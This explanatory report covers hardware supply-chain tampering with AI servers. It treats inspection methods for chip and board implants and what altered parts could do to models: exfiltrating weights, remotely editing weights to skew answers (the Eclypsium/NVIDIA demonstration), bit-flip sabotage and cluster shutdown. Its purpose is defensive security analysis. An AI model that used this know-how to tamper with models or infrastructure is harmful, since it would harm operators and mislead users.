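Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues patented a related method in *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (2021). It builds one three-dimensional image from the design and another from the factory's measurements, then compares them. The comparison is meant to reveal added circuits and swapped masks.

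Both proposals could cover far more chips than dissection can, but scanning every GPU die at every major step would take an enormous amount of microscope time. The foundry would also have to let outsiders work on its production line, which could expose its trade secrets. If the foundry supplied the measurements itself, it could falsify them.

### Who can use each method

Most of these methods require files, clean chips or factory access that a buyer of AI servers does not have.

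| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Electron-microscope comparison | The layout, a laboratory and chips to destroy | The chip designer, or a laboratory working with it |
| Power, timing or emission fingerprint | Chips known to be clean and a fixed test program | The designer, or a large buyer with a trusted sample |
| On-chip sensors | Circuits added before manufacture | The designer, and buyers to whom it gives the readings |
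| Split manufacturing | Two compatible factories | The designer |
| Production-line data | The layout and access to the factory | The foundry, or an outside inspector it admits |

A buyer without the layout can still compare chips with one another, under a microscope or by their power use. This could expose a few altered GPUs in a large order, but not a trojan that the foundry put in all of them.

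Google and Amazon can more easily make this comparison for the AI chips they design themselves, because they or their design partners have the layouts. A company that buys NVIDIA's GPUs would have to persuade NVIDIA to do the comparison or to share its layout with an independent laboratory. NVIDIA has good reason not to share the layout, which is one of its most valuable secrets and would help anyone planning to add a trojan if it leaked.

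## Finding added or replaced parts on a circuit board, 2018 to 2026

A circuit board is easier to inspect than the chips on it, because its parts are large enough to see and a buyer can examine them without the chip maker's secret layouts. Inspection is still difficult because a board has many parts, and an attacker could replace any of them or add another. In Securing Hardware's guide *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, Joe FitzPatrick expects a server motherboard to have at least ten components with firmware, 100 active logic components and 1,000 passive ones, such as resistors and capacitors.

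### Weighing and looking

Weighing a server takes a minute and costs almost nothing, but it can reveal only large additions. Servers often weigh over 20 kilograms, so a chip the size and weight of a grain of rice, about 25 milligrams, would change the total by about one part in a million. Solder and cables vary by far more than that. A scale might reveal a phone-sized tracker, like some that Reuters' sources described in AI servers, if the inspector knew the server's normal weight to within about 100 grams. There appear to be no published tests of weighing as a way to find implants.

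An attacker can also remove something to make room for what they add. In the pagers that exploded in Lebanon, the explosive was probably inside the battery packs. Sarker and colleagues think the reduced battery capacity could have raised suspicion in a detailed inspection.

Opening the case and comparing the board with photographs takes longer but reveals more. Wood points out that an implant attached to a finished board needs wires that a trained observer can see. Hudson's replacement resistor is an exception because it takes the place of an existing part. In his annotated transcript, Hudson corrects its success rate on real hardware from one attempt in eight to about one in 80.

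### Automated optical comparison

A camera and software can do the same comparison faster. The software finds each component in high-resolution photographs and checks it against the design or a golden sample. *FPIC* (2022), which presents labeled board images for training such software, describes optical inspection as central to most cost-effective checks on assembled boards. *PCB Component Detection using Computer Vision for Hardware Assurance* (2022) identifies components by color, shape and texture, and warns that how the images are taken can significantly affect the results.

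The best-known claim about this method's speed dates from October 4, 2018, the day of Bloomberg's first article. The Florida Institute for Cybersecurity Research (2018) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that the institute's semiautomated system "could have identified in seconds" the alleged Supermicro chips. The system combines photographs and microscope images with X-ray scans and compares the result with the intended design. The claim was a prediction, because nobody had made one of the alleged chips available for public testing. The estimate probably excludes the time needed to X-ray a server board.

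In principle, a good camera can see any part on the surface, so an attacker gains more by making an implant look like the original part than by making it smaller. An implant in the same package as the original looks the same in a photograph, and a heat sink can hide an implant completely. Some of the sensor trojans designed by Wang and colleagues work mainly by changing the electrical values of existing parts, which a camera cannot measure.

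### X-rays and CT scans

X-rays can show a board's internal wiring and the connections inside a chip package. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) lists missing or misaligned parts and fused or broken copper tracks among the faults X-rays can reveal. Hudson notes that X-rays might not distinguish a genuine chip from a counterfeit with different circuits in the same package.

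*The Secret Life of Supply Chains*, a slide deck by Sophia D'Antoine, shows how much work it takes to inspect a board. In one assessment, her team counted about 76 parts per motherboard that it presumed to be active. The team took about 500 X-ray images of each board for an overview and about 450 more to examine the communications ports in detail. Inspectors with 10 to 15 years of experience analyzed each image twice. At one minute per reading, a single board would take almost 32 hours.

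Even this might miss an extra chip inside another chip's package. According to the slides, an X-ray from above does not show the extra chip while the package is on the board, and the inspector cannot get a side view there. The extra chip is likely to be visible from the side after the package is removed, but a buyer cannot remove packages from every server and still use the servers.

Computed tomography (CT) combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image, so an inspector can examine the board one layer at a time. It works best on small samples, because a large board blocks much of the beam when edge-on. Securing Hardware's *hardware implants* suggests hiding components inside one of a board's many metal capacitors, since an X-ray would show a capacitor where the inspector expected one. A careful inspector might still notice the contents, because the casings are usually thin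 aluminum, which X-rays pass through easily.

### Oddities on Supermicro boards

Neither River Loop Security's review of Supermicro boards nor a test commissioned by Supermicro found a malicious chip. But Hudson reports that D'Antoine, who took boards apart with River Loop, found places where the labels printed on the board did not match the installed components. At least one component was on a test pad, a metal contact meant for measuring instruments. An X-ray showed that it was an inductor, a harmless coil.

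Hudson said in his talk that the unexpected parts turned out to be real signal conditioning components, the kind of part that Bloomberg's spy chips supposedly resembled. An inspector who knew only Bloomberg's description could easily have reported one as an implant.

Hudson also mentions people who found strange hardware inside an Ethernet socket and assumed it was an implant, but many of these sockets contain small transformers. Yossi Appleboum's report of an altered Ethernet connector at a telecom company could reflect the same mistake, although he also described unusual network traffic.

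FitzPatrick tells inspectors to look first for an engineering or business reason. The documents may be out of date, or the manufacturer may have corrected a mistake or bought a cheaper compatible chip. Inspectors should consider fraud next. He writes that almost every published picture of a "hardware implant" shows a device for getting a counterfeit past a check, like the extra board F-Secure found in a fake Cisco switch.

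False alarms can outnumber real discoveries. Suppose one board in 1,000 is altered, and an inspection flags every altered board but also 2% of the clean ones. Among 1,000 boards, it would flag about 21, of which 20 would be clean. Fully tearing down every flagged board would be impractical. FitzPatrick describes a teardown that involves identifying every component, X-raying the board, and then removing and opening the parts, down to the resistors. He puts the cost at six or perhaps seven figures.

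Good documentation from the manufacturer would make many of these cases easy to resolve. Hudson recommends open designs such as those of the Open Compute Project, whose servers come with full circuit diagrams and board layouts. A buyer could then check whether a part on a test pad belonged there.

### How impedance testing works

An electrical test can check many parts at once without visual inspection. Chips get their current from the board's power delivery network, which consists of voltage regulators, copper layers, and capacitors that keep the supply steady. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) tests for changes in this network's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current at each frequency.

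An added chip changes the impedance even when it is switched off. To the power network, it behaves roughly like a resistor, a coil and a capacitor connected in a row between power and ground. The impedance of this row is

|*Z*| = √(*R*² + (2π*fL* − 1/(2π*fC*))²)

where *f* is the frequency, *R* the resistance, *L* the inductance of the coil and *C* the capacitance. At low frequencies the capacitor blocks the current, so the chip has little effect. At the frequency 1/(2π√(*LC*)), the two terms in parentheses cancel, and current flows through the chip easily. This can produce a dip in the board's impedance curve.

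Zhu and colleagues tested this with an ATtiny85, the type of chip Monta Elkins soldered into a Cisco firewall. They modeled it with a capacitance of 0.9 nanofarads and an inductance of 21 nanohenries, which puts the dip at about 37 megahertz. They measured a dip at 30 megahertz on the real board.

A full test has five steps:

1. The inspector switches the board off and chooses several measuring points on its power network.
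2. An instrument called a vector network analyzer sends signals into these points at 1,024 frequencies between 300 kilohertz and 3 gigahertz, and records what comes back.
3. Software converts the signals into impedance. For a single point, *Parasitic Circus* (2024) gives the formula *Z* = *Z*₀(1 + *S*)/(1 − *S*), where *S* is the reflected signal relative to the one sent and *Z*₀ is the impedance of the cable, usually 50 ohms. If *S* is −0.9, for example, the board's impedance is about 2.6 ohms. Zhu and colleagues use a more precise two-connection version and also measure between points, so *n* points give *n*(*n* + 1)/2 curves.
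4. The software compares each curve with the same curve from a genuine board, using the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other, neither ever turning back. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.
5. The software combines the distances for all the curves into one score. It flags the board if the score is unusually high compared with the scores between genuine boards, for example more than three standard deviations above their average.

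### Impedance results and limits

Zhu and colleagues built ten Arduino Dues, which are small hobbyist boards, and added malicious circuits to five of them. Measurements at five points separated the two groups perfectly. Measurements at a single point were 62% to 91% accurate, depending on its location. Five altered boards are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a test that misses a quarter of altered boards would still have a 24% chance of detecting all five.

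A test on PC motherboards is more relevant to servers. The researchers bought four boards from one production line and three from another. The two groups differed in a single power transistor, and their impedance curves told them apart. When the researchers swapped this transistor between four of the boards, the curves swapped too, which is good evidence that the transistor caused the difference. They also identified three counterfeit Intel network cards by measuring through the motherboard the cards were plugged into.

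The smallest change the paper reports detecting was only simulated. The paper gives it as an extra capacitance of 1.8 femtofarads, or 0.00005 times that of the ATtiny85, but by its own figure for that chip, the result should be 45 femtofarads. Either value is smaller than the capacitance it gives for one of the smallest chip packages available. The paper does not state the time needed per board. The electrical measurement should be quick, so most of the time would go into positioning the probes.

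Ordinary variation between parts can hide a small implant or cause a false alarm. In simulations, the method detected the ATtiny85 well even when component values varied by up to 20%. With one type of physical development board, however, two genuine boards with processors made 12 weeks apart differed more from each other than a genuine board did from one with a recycled processor. The researchers recommend collecting reference curves from every batch, but this requires trusted boards from each one.

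Temperature also affects the measurement because it changes the capacitors' values. A 10% drop in capacitance would raise the frequency of the dip described above by about 5%. Zhu and colleagues report no temperature tests. Letting every board reach the same room temperature before measuring it should reduce the problem.

An attacker can try to hide an implant beside the board's own capacitors, which carry most of the high-frequency current and so mask the implant. In simulations of this attack, measuring at single points elsewhere on the board detected the implant no better than guessing. Measuring between points on either side of the implant worked much better, but adding more capacitors reduced the accuracy. Powerful processors need many capacitors, so implants are likely to be hard to detect this way on a GPU board.

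An implant that does not use the power network could avoid the test. Zhu and colleagues thought an implant could draw power from a data signal, but wrote that nobody had reported one that did. However, Hudson had described one in 2018 that takes its power from the current between the flash chip and the BMC.

The same kind of measurement can help detect counterfeits. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) used a portable analyzer to distinguish aged chips from new ones without running software on them. *Parasitic Circus* explores whether inspectors could do without golden samples. It models the power network as a circuit and simulates how each component affects the reflected signal.

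### Anti-Tamper Radio

The methods so far examine a board at one moment. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues proposed continuously monitoring the inside of a closed metal case. One antenna sends radio waves, and another receives them after they bounce around the components. Moving or adding an object changes the received signal, and the system raises an alarm if the signal differs too much from a reference recorded earlier.

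The researchers tested this on a running Dell server with holes drilled in its lid. To simulate a spy's probe, a robot lowered a 1-millimeter-thick metal needle 40 millimeters into the case at 117 positions. For ten days, the researchers alternated the processors between idle and full load, which changed their temperature by more than 20°C. The received signal shifted with the load, so they discarded the 30% of frequencies that had varied most during an initial calibration.

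The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the positions, with no false alarms. A version with two radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. In an empty box, the researchers detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick at a depth of 16 millimeters.

The researchers set the alarm threshold for these results after the experiment, at a level that no normal reading exceeded. Operators of a real system would have to set it in advance. Each reading took 250 milliseconds, and the researchers averaged ten readings per result, so a server could produce about 34,560 results a day. Across 10,000 servers, a false-alarm rate of one in a million results would mean about 346 false alarms a day.

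The antennas also covered some areas poorly. The robot could reach 170 positions, but the researchers limited the long test to a region with good coverage. The system is less sensitive near the walls of the case, and the underside of the motherboard would probably be unprotected.

### Adding a reconfigurable surface, 2025

Fans are a problem for this method because their blades keep changing the path of the radio waves. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) added a panel of 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. Software can switch each reflector between two states, which changes how the waves travel inside the case. The researchers inserted a 0.3-millimeter needle 20 millimeters deep at 250 positions.

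With the panel, the method could use a range of frequencies 20 megahertz wide instead of 7 gigahertz, which makes it easier to comply with radio regulations. The table shows how the fan affected this narrower version. "Tuned" means software had chosen the reflector settings that kept the signal steadiest while the fan was running.

| Reflectors | Fan | Alarm threshold set with | False alarms | Needles missed |
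|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Fan off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random | On | Fan off | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random | On | Fan on | 0% | 77.0% |
| Tuned | On | Fan off | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Tuned | On | Fan on | 0% | 22.8% |

Tuning nearly eliminated the effect of one fan, but the system still missed at least a fifth of the needles. In a separate test with the full 7 gigahertz, it missed none.

The panel also makes the system harder to fool. An attacker with an identical computer could measure how the needle changes the signal and transmit a second signal to cancel the change. If the reflectors are arranged randomly and the arrangement is secret, the attacker does not know what to transmit. In simulations based on the measurements, this attack hid fewer than 10% of the needles at the best frequencies. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues left the effects of temperature, humidity and aging to later work.

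Both versions detect only changes made after someone records the reference, so they can protect a server in transit or storage, but not during manufacturing. Neither team tested an added chip. The system would probably detect an attacker opening the case, even if the chip was too small to notice.

Staat and colleagues expect wider swings in temperature and humidity during shipping than in a laboratory, as well as vibration and shocks. The monitor also needs a battery. Because the owner must treat a loss of power as possible tampering, a flat battery would cause another false alarm.

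### Seals and protective enclosures

Tamper-evident seals are much cheaper than radio monitoring. They are meant to tear or deform permanently when someone opens a box or case, so the buyer can see the damage on arrival. This works only if the buyer knows what an intact seal looks like and checks it carefully.

Tamper-evident seals have a poor record against skilled attackers. The computer scientist Andrew Appel showed that he could remove and replace the seals on New Jersey's voting machines, and in 2011 he concluded that the state's procedures for using them had been "not at all effective". The NSA's interdiction staff also opened and repackaged equipment on its way to customers, who were not supposed to notice. A buyer can make it harder to replace a seal undetected by getting the seal numbers and close-up photographs from the manufacturer separately from the shipment, so that a replacement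 has to match them.

Stronger enclosures react when someone breaks in. The simplest have a switch under the lid, which a skilled attacker may be able to bypass. Hardware security modules, which are small computers that protect encryption keys, may have much better defenses. IBM's 4767, for example, has a mesh of fine conductors around its circuits and erases its secrets if the mesh or other sensors detect an intrusion.

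Staat and colleagues knew of no public, successful real-world attack on the most advanced of these modules. But in 2008, researchers at Cambridge reported that they had used a needle to get past the protection in two cheaper devices, both card payment terminals, and read card data and PINs.

A mesh is expensive to make and difficult to extend to a whole server, which needs openings for air, cables and repairs. A new server has few secrets to erase during shipping, but it could erase the key that proves its identity. It would then fail attestation on arrival, even if the seals on the box looked intact.

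## What altered hardware could do to an AI model, 2024 to 2026

An attacker might use an altered part to try to copy a model's weights (its learned parameters), change its answers, spoil a training run or shut down a whole cluster. How much inspection an AI company should pay for depends on what the part would let the attacker do.

### Copying the weights

Weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training one. The research institute RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. It estimates that someone with such a model's weights could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

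An altered part can copy a model's weights only if they pass through it unencrypted. The weights normally travel from storage through a network card and the server's main memory to the GPUs. The network card is the most useful of these parts to an attacker because it handles the weights and connects to other machines.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypting the links between AI chips could help protect a model's weights. NVIDIA says its protected mode for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers leaves NVLink connections unencrypted to improve performance. An altered NVLink switch could therefore read the traffic between GPUs, which includes weights in some training setups.

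The attacker then has to get the weights out of the building. RAND notes that the largest models' weights take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. The time in seconds needed to send *B* bytes over a channel that carries *r* bits per second is

*t* = 8*B*/*r*

The table applies this to one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes.

| Channel speed | Example | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
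| 1 kilobit per second | A faint radio signal | About 250 years |
| 100 kilobits per second | The management link in Oberli's network card experiment | 2.5 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 0.1% of a 1-gigabit stream of ordinary traffic | 93 days |
| 100 megabits per second | An internet connection that nobody monitors | 22 hours |

At 100 kilobits per second, the model would be badly out of date before the attacker had all of it. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to four would cut the time to about eight months, usually with only a modest loss of quality, but a very small implant could not do the rounding itself. A hundred implants, each sending a different part of the unrounded model, could finish in about nine days, but every extra implant would add to the risk of discovery.

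Slow channels are much more dangerous when the secret is small. A 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a second to send at 1 kilobit per second. In NVIDIA's confidential computing system, the customer can release a model's decryption key to a server that has passed attestation. An attacker who already had the encrypted weights would need only that key to read them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some valuable research techniques fit into a brief conversation. A 100-kilobyte file describing one would take about 13 minutes to send at the same speed.

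### Changing the model's answers

To change a model's answers, an attacker needs a part that can write to the memory holding the model. An altered network card or BMC might be able to do this, and the 2023 accelerator trojan replaced parameters inside the chip. The attacker does not have to send any data out, but does have to know which parameters to change, and can experiment on a copy if the model is publicly released. If the model is secret, it may be easier to change the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model.

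Careless changes tend to break a model rather than steer its behavior. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000. A program accesses some parts of the memory so intensively that electrical interference flips bits elsewhere. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small 16-bit weight multiplies the weight by 65,536 (2^16), so 0.01 becomes about 655.

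*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that one such bit flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Osborne writes that no software patch can fix the flaw, but error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, and owners of this card can switch it on. The attack needs only a program running on the GPU, not altered hardware. It suits sabotage better than influence, because people would soon notice a model that got almost everything wrong.

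### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration, October 2026

Eclypsium and NVIDIA published a subtler demonstration on October 29, 2026. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of a CNN report, the attacker needs access to the server's BMC or to its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Certain protective settings must also be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

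The researchers used this method to alter a model's weights remotely, and the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second example, a tampered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. The attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

These accounts do not mention any added or substituted part. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes tampering with firmware and software, and identifies the host machine as the easiest target. The demonstration is therefore evidence of what someone who controls a genuine DPU or BMC can do, but not of how easily they could get that control. It is still relevant to supply-chain tampering because an attacker who altered either part before delivery could start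 with the same control. Hudson's implant, for example, gave him control of a BMC.

The usual checks would miss the change because they happen too early. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium on an "integrity gap" between the model the operator verified and the one producing answers. NVIDIA's attestation has this gap too, since NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at startup. Eclypsium also warns that a small change could make a model produce insecure code, such as code "weakening certificate validation", the check that a program is talking to the right server.

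NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That fits the conditions Kalaycı gives, but it helps only operators who turn the protections on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two attacks that use flipped bits in a graphics card's memory to take over the whole computer. They work only if the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, is off. The post reports that the BIOS leaves it off by default. Cloud companies that assign GPUs to virtual machines normally need the IOMMU on, so they should be less exposed.

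Eclypsium sells products that check for this kind of tampering and has announced that it joined NVIDIA's program for startups (Eclypsium, 2025), so its claims about how serious the threat is deserve some caution. But NVIDIA had little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in its own platform, and two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

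### Corrupting a training run

An attacker could try to corrupt training through the GPUs' arithmetic circuits, their memory or the network between them. A single altered GPU would have little influence on a large run. In the simplest arrangement, each of *N* GPUs uses different data to calculate a correction to the weights, and the cluster averages the results. If one GPU adds an error *d* to its correction, the average changes by only *d*/*N*. With 16,384 GPUs, the attacker would need either a very large error, which monitoring software could spot, or a small one that pushed the weights in the same direction for a long time.

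A network switch would be a better target, because some NVIDIA switches add up the GPUs' corrections. An altered switch could change the total that many GPUs receive. But the attacker would have to predict how the change would affect the finished model, which is hard even for the people training it. An attacker who wanted a particular behavior would do better to plant false training data or edit a saved copy of the weights.

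An attacker who only wants to waste time and money could hide sabotage among ordinary breakdowns. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, and attributed most of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers might mistake a sabotaged GPU for another faulty part and replace it, which would end the attack without anyone discovering it.

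### Disabling a cluster

Altered hardware is best suited to shutting a cluster down. The attacker does not need to understand the model or send any data out, and a timer can trigger the shutdown in place of an incoming command. Possible targets include power supplies, BMCs, switches and optical transceivers.

To stop a cluster for weeks, an attacker would probably have to tamper with a whole batch of parts and make them fail together while replacements were scarce. A DGX GB300 rack should survive the loss of one of its 48 power supply units, and training software saves its progress regularly, so a brief failure would lose only the work done since the last save. Such an attack would normally work only once, because the owner would then investigate the supplier.

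Software can also cause disruption, though not always on this scale. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, October 2026) reported a flaw that affected hundreds of exposed GPU servers. Crashing the monitoring would not by itself stop the GPUs, but it could hide a fault from their operators.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for security guidance on model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 distinct ways to attack. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the supply-chain methods among them: getting in through a company's equipment, compromising third-party code in its software, and exploiting vendors' access to its systems. RAND also defined five security levels, based on which attackers a company should be able to stop.

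| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | The same hackers' top-priority operations |

Interdiction and factory implants are mainly tools for governments, so a company would worry about them mostly at SL4 and SL5. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and using confidential computing to protect them while the model runs. For SL5, it also recommends isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that answers queries without revealing the weights. A bandwidth limit is especially useful against implants because it can work even if nobody finds them, provided the device that enforces it has not been compromised.

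These levels cover only the theft of weights. RAND leaves out attacks on a model's integrity or availability, so it does not address the Eclypsium demonstration, corrupted training or a disabled cluster. Some of its measures would still help. For example, an isolated network also makes it harder to send commands to an implant. In July 2026, RAND applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, with 44 attack methods and five new levels, but that work is also about keeping secrets.

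*SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the highest security level into requirements for AI data centers. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, so a company might face implants that no published experiment has demonstrated. Skeptics object that companies will never accept such strict isolation and supply-chain rules, and will adopt weaker ones that they call equivalent.

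### Implants compared with cheaper attacks

Eclypsium tells customers that operators "blindly" trust AI hardware, and that some of it arrives with tampered or counterfeit components. The evidence for counterfeits is strong, but there is no public case of a spy agency altering an AI server to steal or change a model. The known leaks of advanced models happened in much simpler ways. RAND counts at least one and arguably two: Meta's first Llama model and a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaked after the companies shared them with outsiders.

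Attackers have many options besides hardware implants. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that AI companies sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* cites a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications. A bribed employee, unlike an implant, can also tell the attacker which files matter.

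Software flaws can give an attacker much of the same access as an implant, without anyone touching the hardware. Eclypsium describes a flaw in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers that an attacker could exploit remotely to install a lasting back door and control the models on the machine. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reported that researchers had used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to make lasting changes to a model's behavior.

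The best reason to take altered hardware seriously is that these cheaper methods of attack may stop working. *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, code that many manufacturers use in their startup firmware. If AI tools help defenders remove such flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, implants will become more attractive by comparison. Isolating a network has a similar effect, because it blocks remote attacks but still lets new equipment in. The NSA used supply-chain operations against isolated networks for this reason.

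Governments also have stronger motives to attack a leading AI company than to attack an ordinary business, and few hardware owners look for implants. Even so, most AI companies should fix weaknesses in passwords, staff access and firmware before paying to X-ray their hardware for implants. Altered hardware could be a leading threat to a company that has already fixed those weaknesses and expects a government to make it a top-priority target.

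## Inspecting dense GPU servers and network switches in 2026

Current AI hardware is awkward to inspect for implants. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, began shipping in the second half of 2026. According to NVIDIA, each rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 compute trays, plus nine trays of NVLink switches. Four cartridges at the back hold 5,000 copper cables totaling over two miles in length. The rack weighs about 4,000 pounds and has 1.3 million components.

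NVIDIA's specifications give a total of 1,296 chips, but this includes only NVIDIA's own chips and the memory beside the GPUs. It leaves out the BMCs, flash chips and voltage regulators, which are easier to tamper with.

Analysts disagree about the price of an Nvidia Vera Rubin rack. Morgan Stanley estimates about $7.8 million, roughly a quarter of it for memory, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* treats that figure as the cost of the parts and links to a Bernstein estimate of $9.1 million.

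*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists ten modules in each compute tray, including two main boards that each carry two GPUs and a CPU. Four network modules connect the tray to other racks, and three more modules handle power, management and general networking. The modules all plug into a midplane, a circuit board that stands upright across the middle of the tray. NVIDIA counts 17,000 components on each main board, about 15 times the minimum that FitzPatrick expects on an ordinary server motherboard. Each tray has sockets for four or eight optical transceivers on the GPU network, which makes 72 or 144 per rack.

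### What gets in an inspector's way

Metal covers most of the electronics. In the GB300 rack, air still cooled the optical modules, drives and power boards, according to Lenovo Press. Vera Rubin trays have no fans, so liquid has to carry away all the heat. According to Chu and colleagues, a single cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, covers each main board, including its memory and voltage regulators. Each network module and switch board also has its own plate, so a rack has at least 117. An inspector cannot photograph a part underneath a cold plate, and the metal would also obscure an X-ray.

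Removing a plate is risky. A layer of liquid metal carries heat from each GPU to its plate, and gold plating protects both surfaces from corrosion. An inspector would have to clean off the liquid metal and apply a new, even layer, or the GPU could overheat. It also conducts electricity, so a stray drop of liquid metal could short-circuit the board.

The boards and cables are hard to examine too. The NVLink switch board has 32 layers, and an X-ray from above shows them all on top of one another. The cable cartridges arrive assembled and tested, so checking individual cables means taking apart a working unit. Opening a module may also affect the warranty, and terms vary between contracts, so a buyer who plans to tear down trays should negotiate that right before ordering.

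Owners are also in a hurry. NVIDIA says only 47 minutes pass between the truck's arrival and the rack being switched on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* describes the fastest sales growth of any product in the company's history. Chu and colleagues estimate the capital cost for a large cloud company at $3.28 per GPU per hour. At that rate, keeping one rack idle for a week of inspection costs about $40,000.

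Some features make inspection easier. A Vera Rubin compute tray has only two internal cables, so an extra wire should stand out. NVIDIA allows customers fewer changes than before, so inspectors have more identical trays to compare. The tray also has no fans, which removes a source of interference for radio-based tamper detection, though nobody has reported testing that method in a tray packed with cold plates.

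### A large network switch

Newer switches have their optics in the same package as the switch chip. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 chip handles 102.4 terabits per second, and the largest model, the SN6800, has four of these chips and 512 ports. Chu and colleagues count 32 optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light, in each chip's package, so the whole switch has 128.

This design removes hundreds of plug-in transceivers that someone could swap. But a buyer who suspects one of the optical engines can't simply unplug it and send it to a laboratory. The SN6800 also contains a bundle of fibers that spreads connections across the four chips. Someone could hide an optical splitter there to copy traffic, but the splitter would divert some of the light, so an unexplained drop in signal strength would be a useful warning.

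Chu and colleagues expect a version with plug-in transceivers, the SN6600, to be more common. An inspector can remove and examine its transceivers, or replace them all, but anyone alone with the switch for a minute can also swap one. The SN6600 is liquid-cooled, so a cold plate probably covers its main chip. NVIDIA's air-cooled Quantum X800-Q3400, an InfiniBand switch with 144 ports, should be easier to open because it has no coolant lines to disconnect.

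### How many trays to check

Suppose a company receives 10,000 compute trays, enough for about 556 racks, and someone has altered five of the trays. If an inspector picks 300 trays at random and uses a perfect test, the chance of finding at least one altered tray is only about 14%. The inspector would have to check about 4,500 trays for a 95% chance.

Real tests miss some implants. The chance of finding at least one altered tray is then approximately

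*P* = 1 − (1 − *sn*/*N*)^*k*

Here *N* is the number of trays delivered, *n* is the number checked, *k* is the number altered, and *s* is the probability that the test detects an implant in an altered tray. The table gives the results for five altered trays in 10,000.

| Trays checked | Test finds every implant | Test finds half | Test finds one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14% | 7% | 3% |
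| 4,500 | 95% | 72% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97% | 67% |

With a test that finds half of all implants, the inspector needs to check about 9,000 trays for a 95% chance of finding at least one implant. If the test finds fewer than about 45% of implants, even checking every tray once gives less than a 95% chance.

The formula also assumes that misses are random. If the implant is under a cold plate and the inspector never lifts the plates, *s* is zero and a larger sample does not help.

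Sampling works much better against seeding. If someone at the factory has altered 100 of the 10,000 trays, a perfect test on 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered tray. If every tray is altered, one thorough teardown could be enough, provided the inspector has the design files.

False alarms add to the cost. If the test wrongly flags 1% of clean trays, checking 4,500 trays would produce about 45 false alarms, along with perhaps two altered trays. FitzPatrick estimates that a full teardown costs six figures or more, so clearing the 45 would cost at least $4.5 million.

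Labor may be an even bigger obstacle. If reading the X-rays of each main board took almost 32 hours, as it would for D'Antoine's server boards, one person would need almost ten years for 300 trays and about 144 years for 4,500.

### Inspection at the factory

The best time to photograph a board is after the factory has soldered on its components but before the cold plate covers them. Chu and colleagues report that manufacturers now fit the plates right after soldering, earlier than they did for previous racks. A company that only assembles trays may therefore never see the boards uncovered.

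A small team of inspectors could cover much of the supply, because Wistron and Foxconn make most of the main boards, and only these two companies and Quanta have automated tray assembly. The inspectors could photograph every board, compare it with the design, and keep the photographs for later checks. They would need to be independent of the factory, and NVIDIA would have to employ them or give them the design files.

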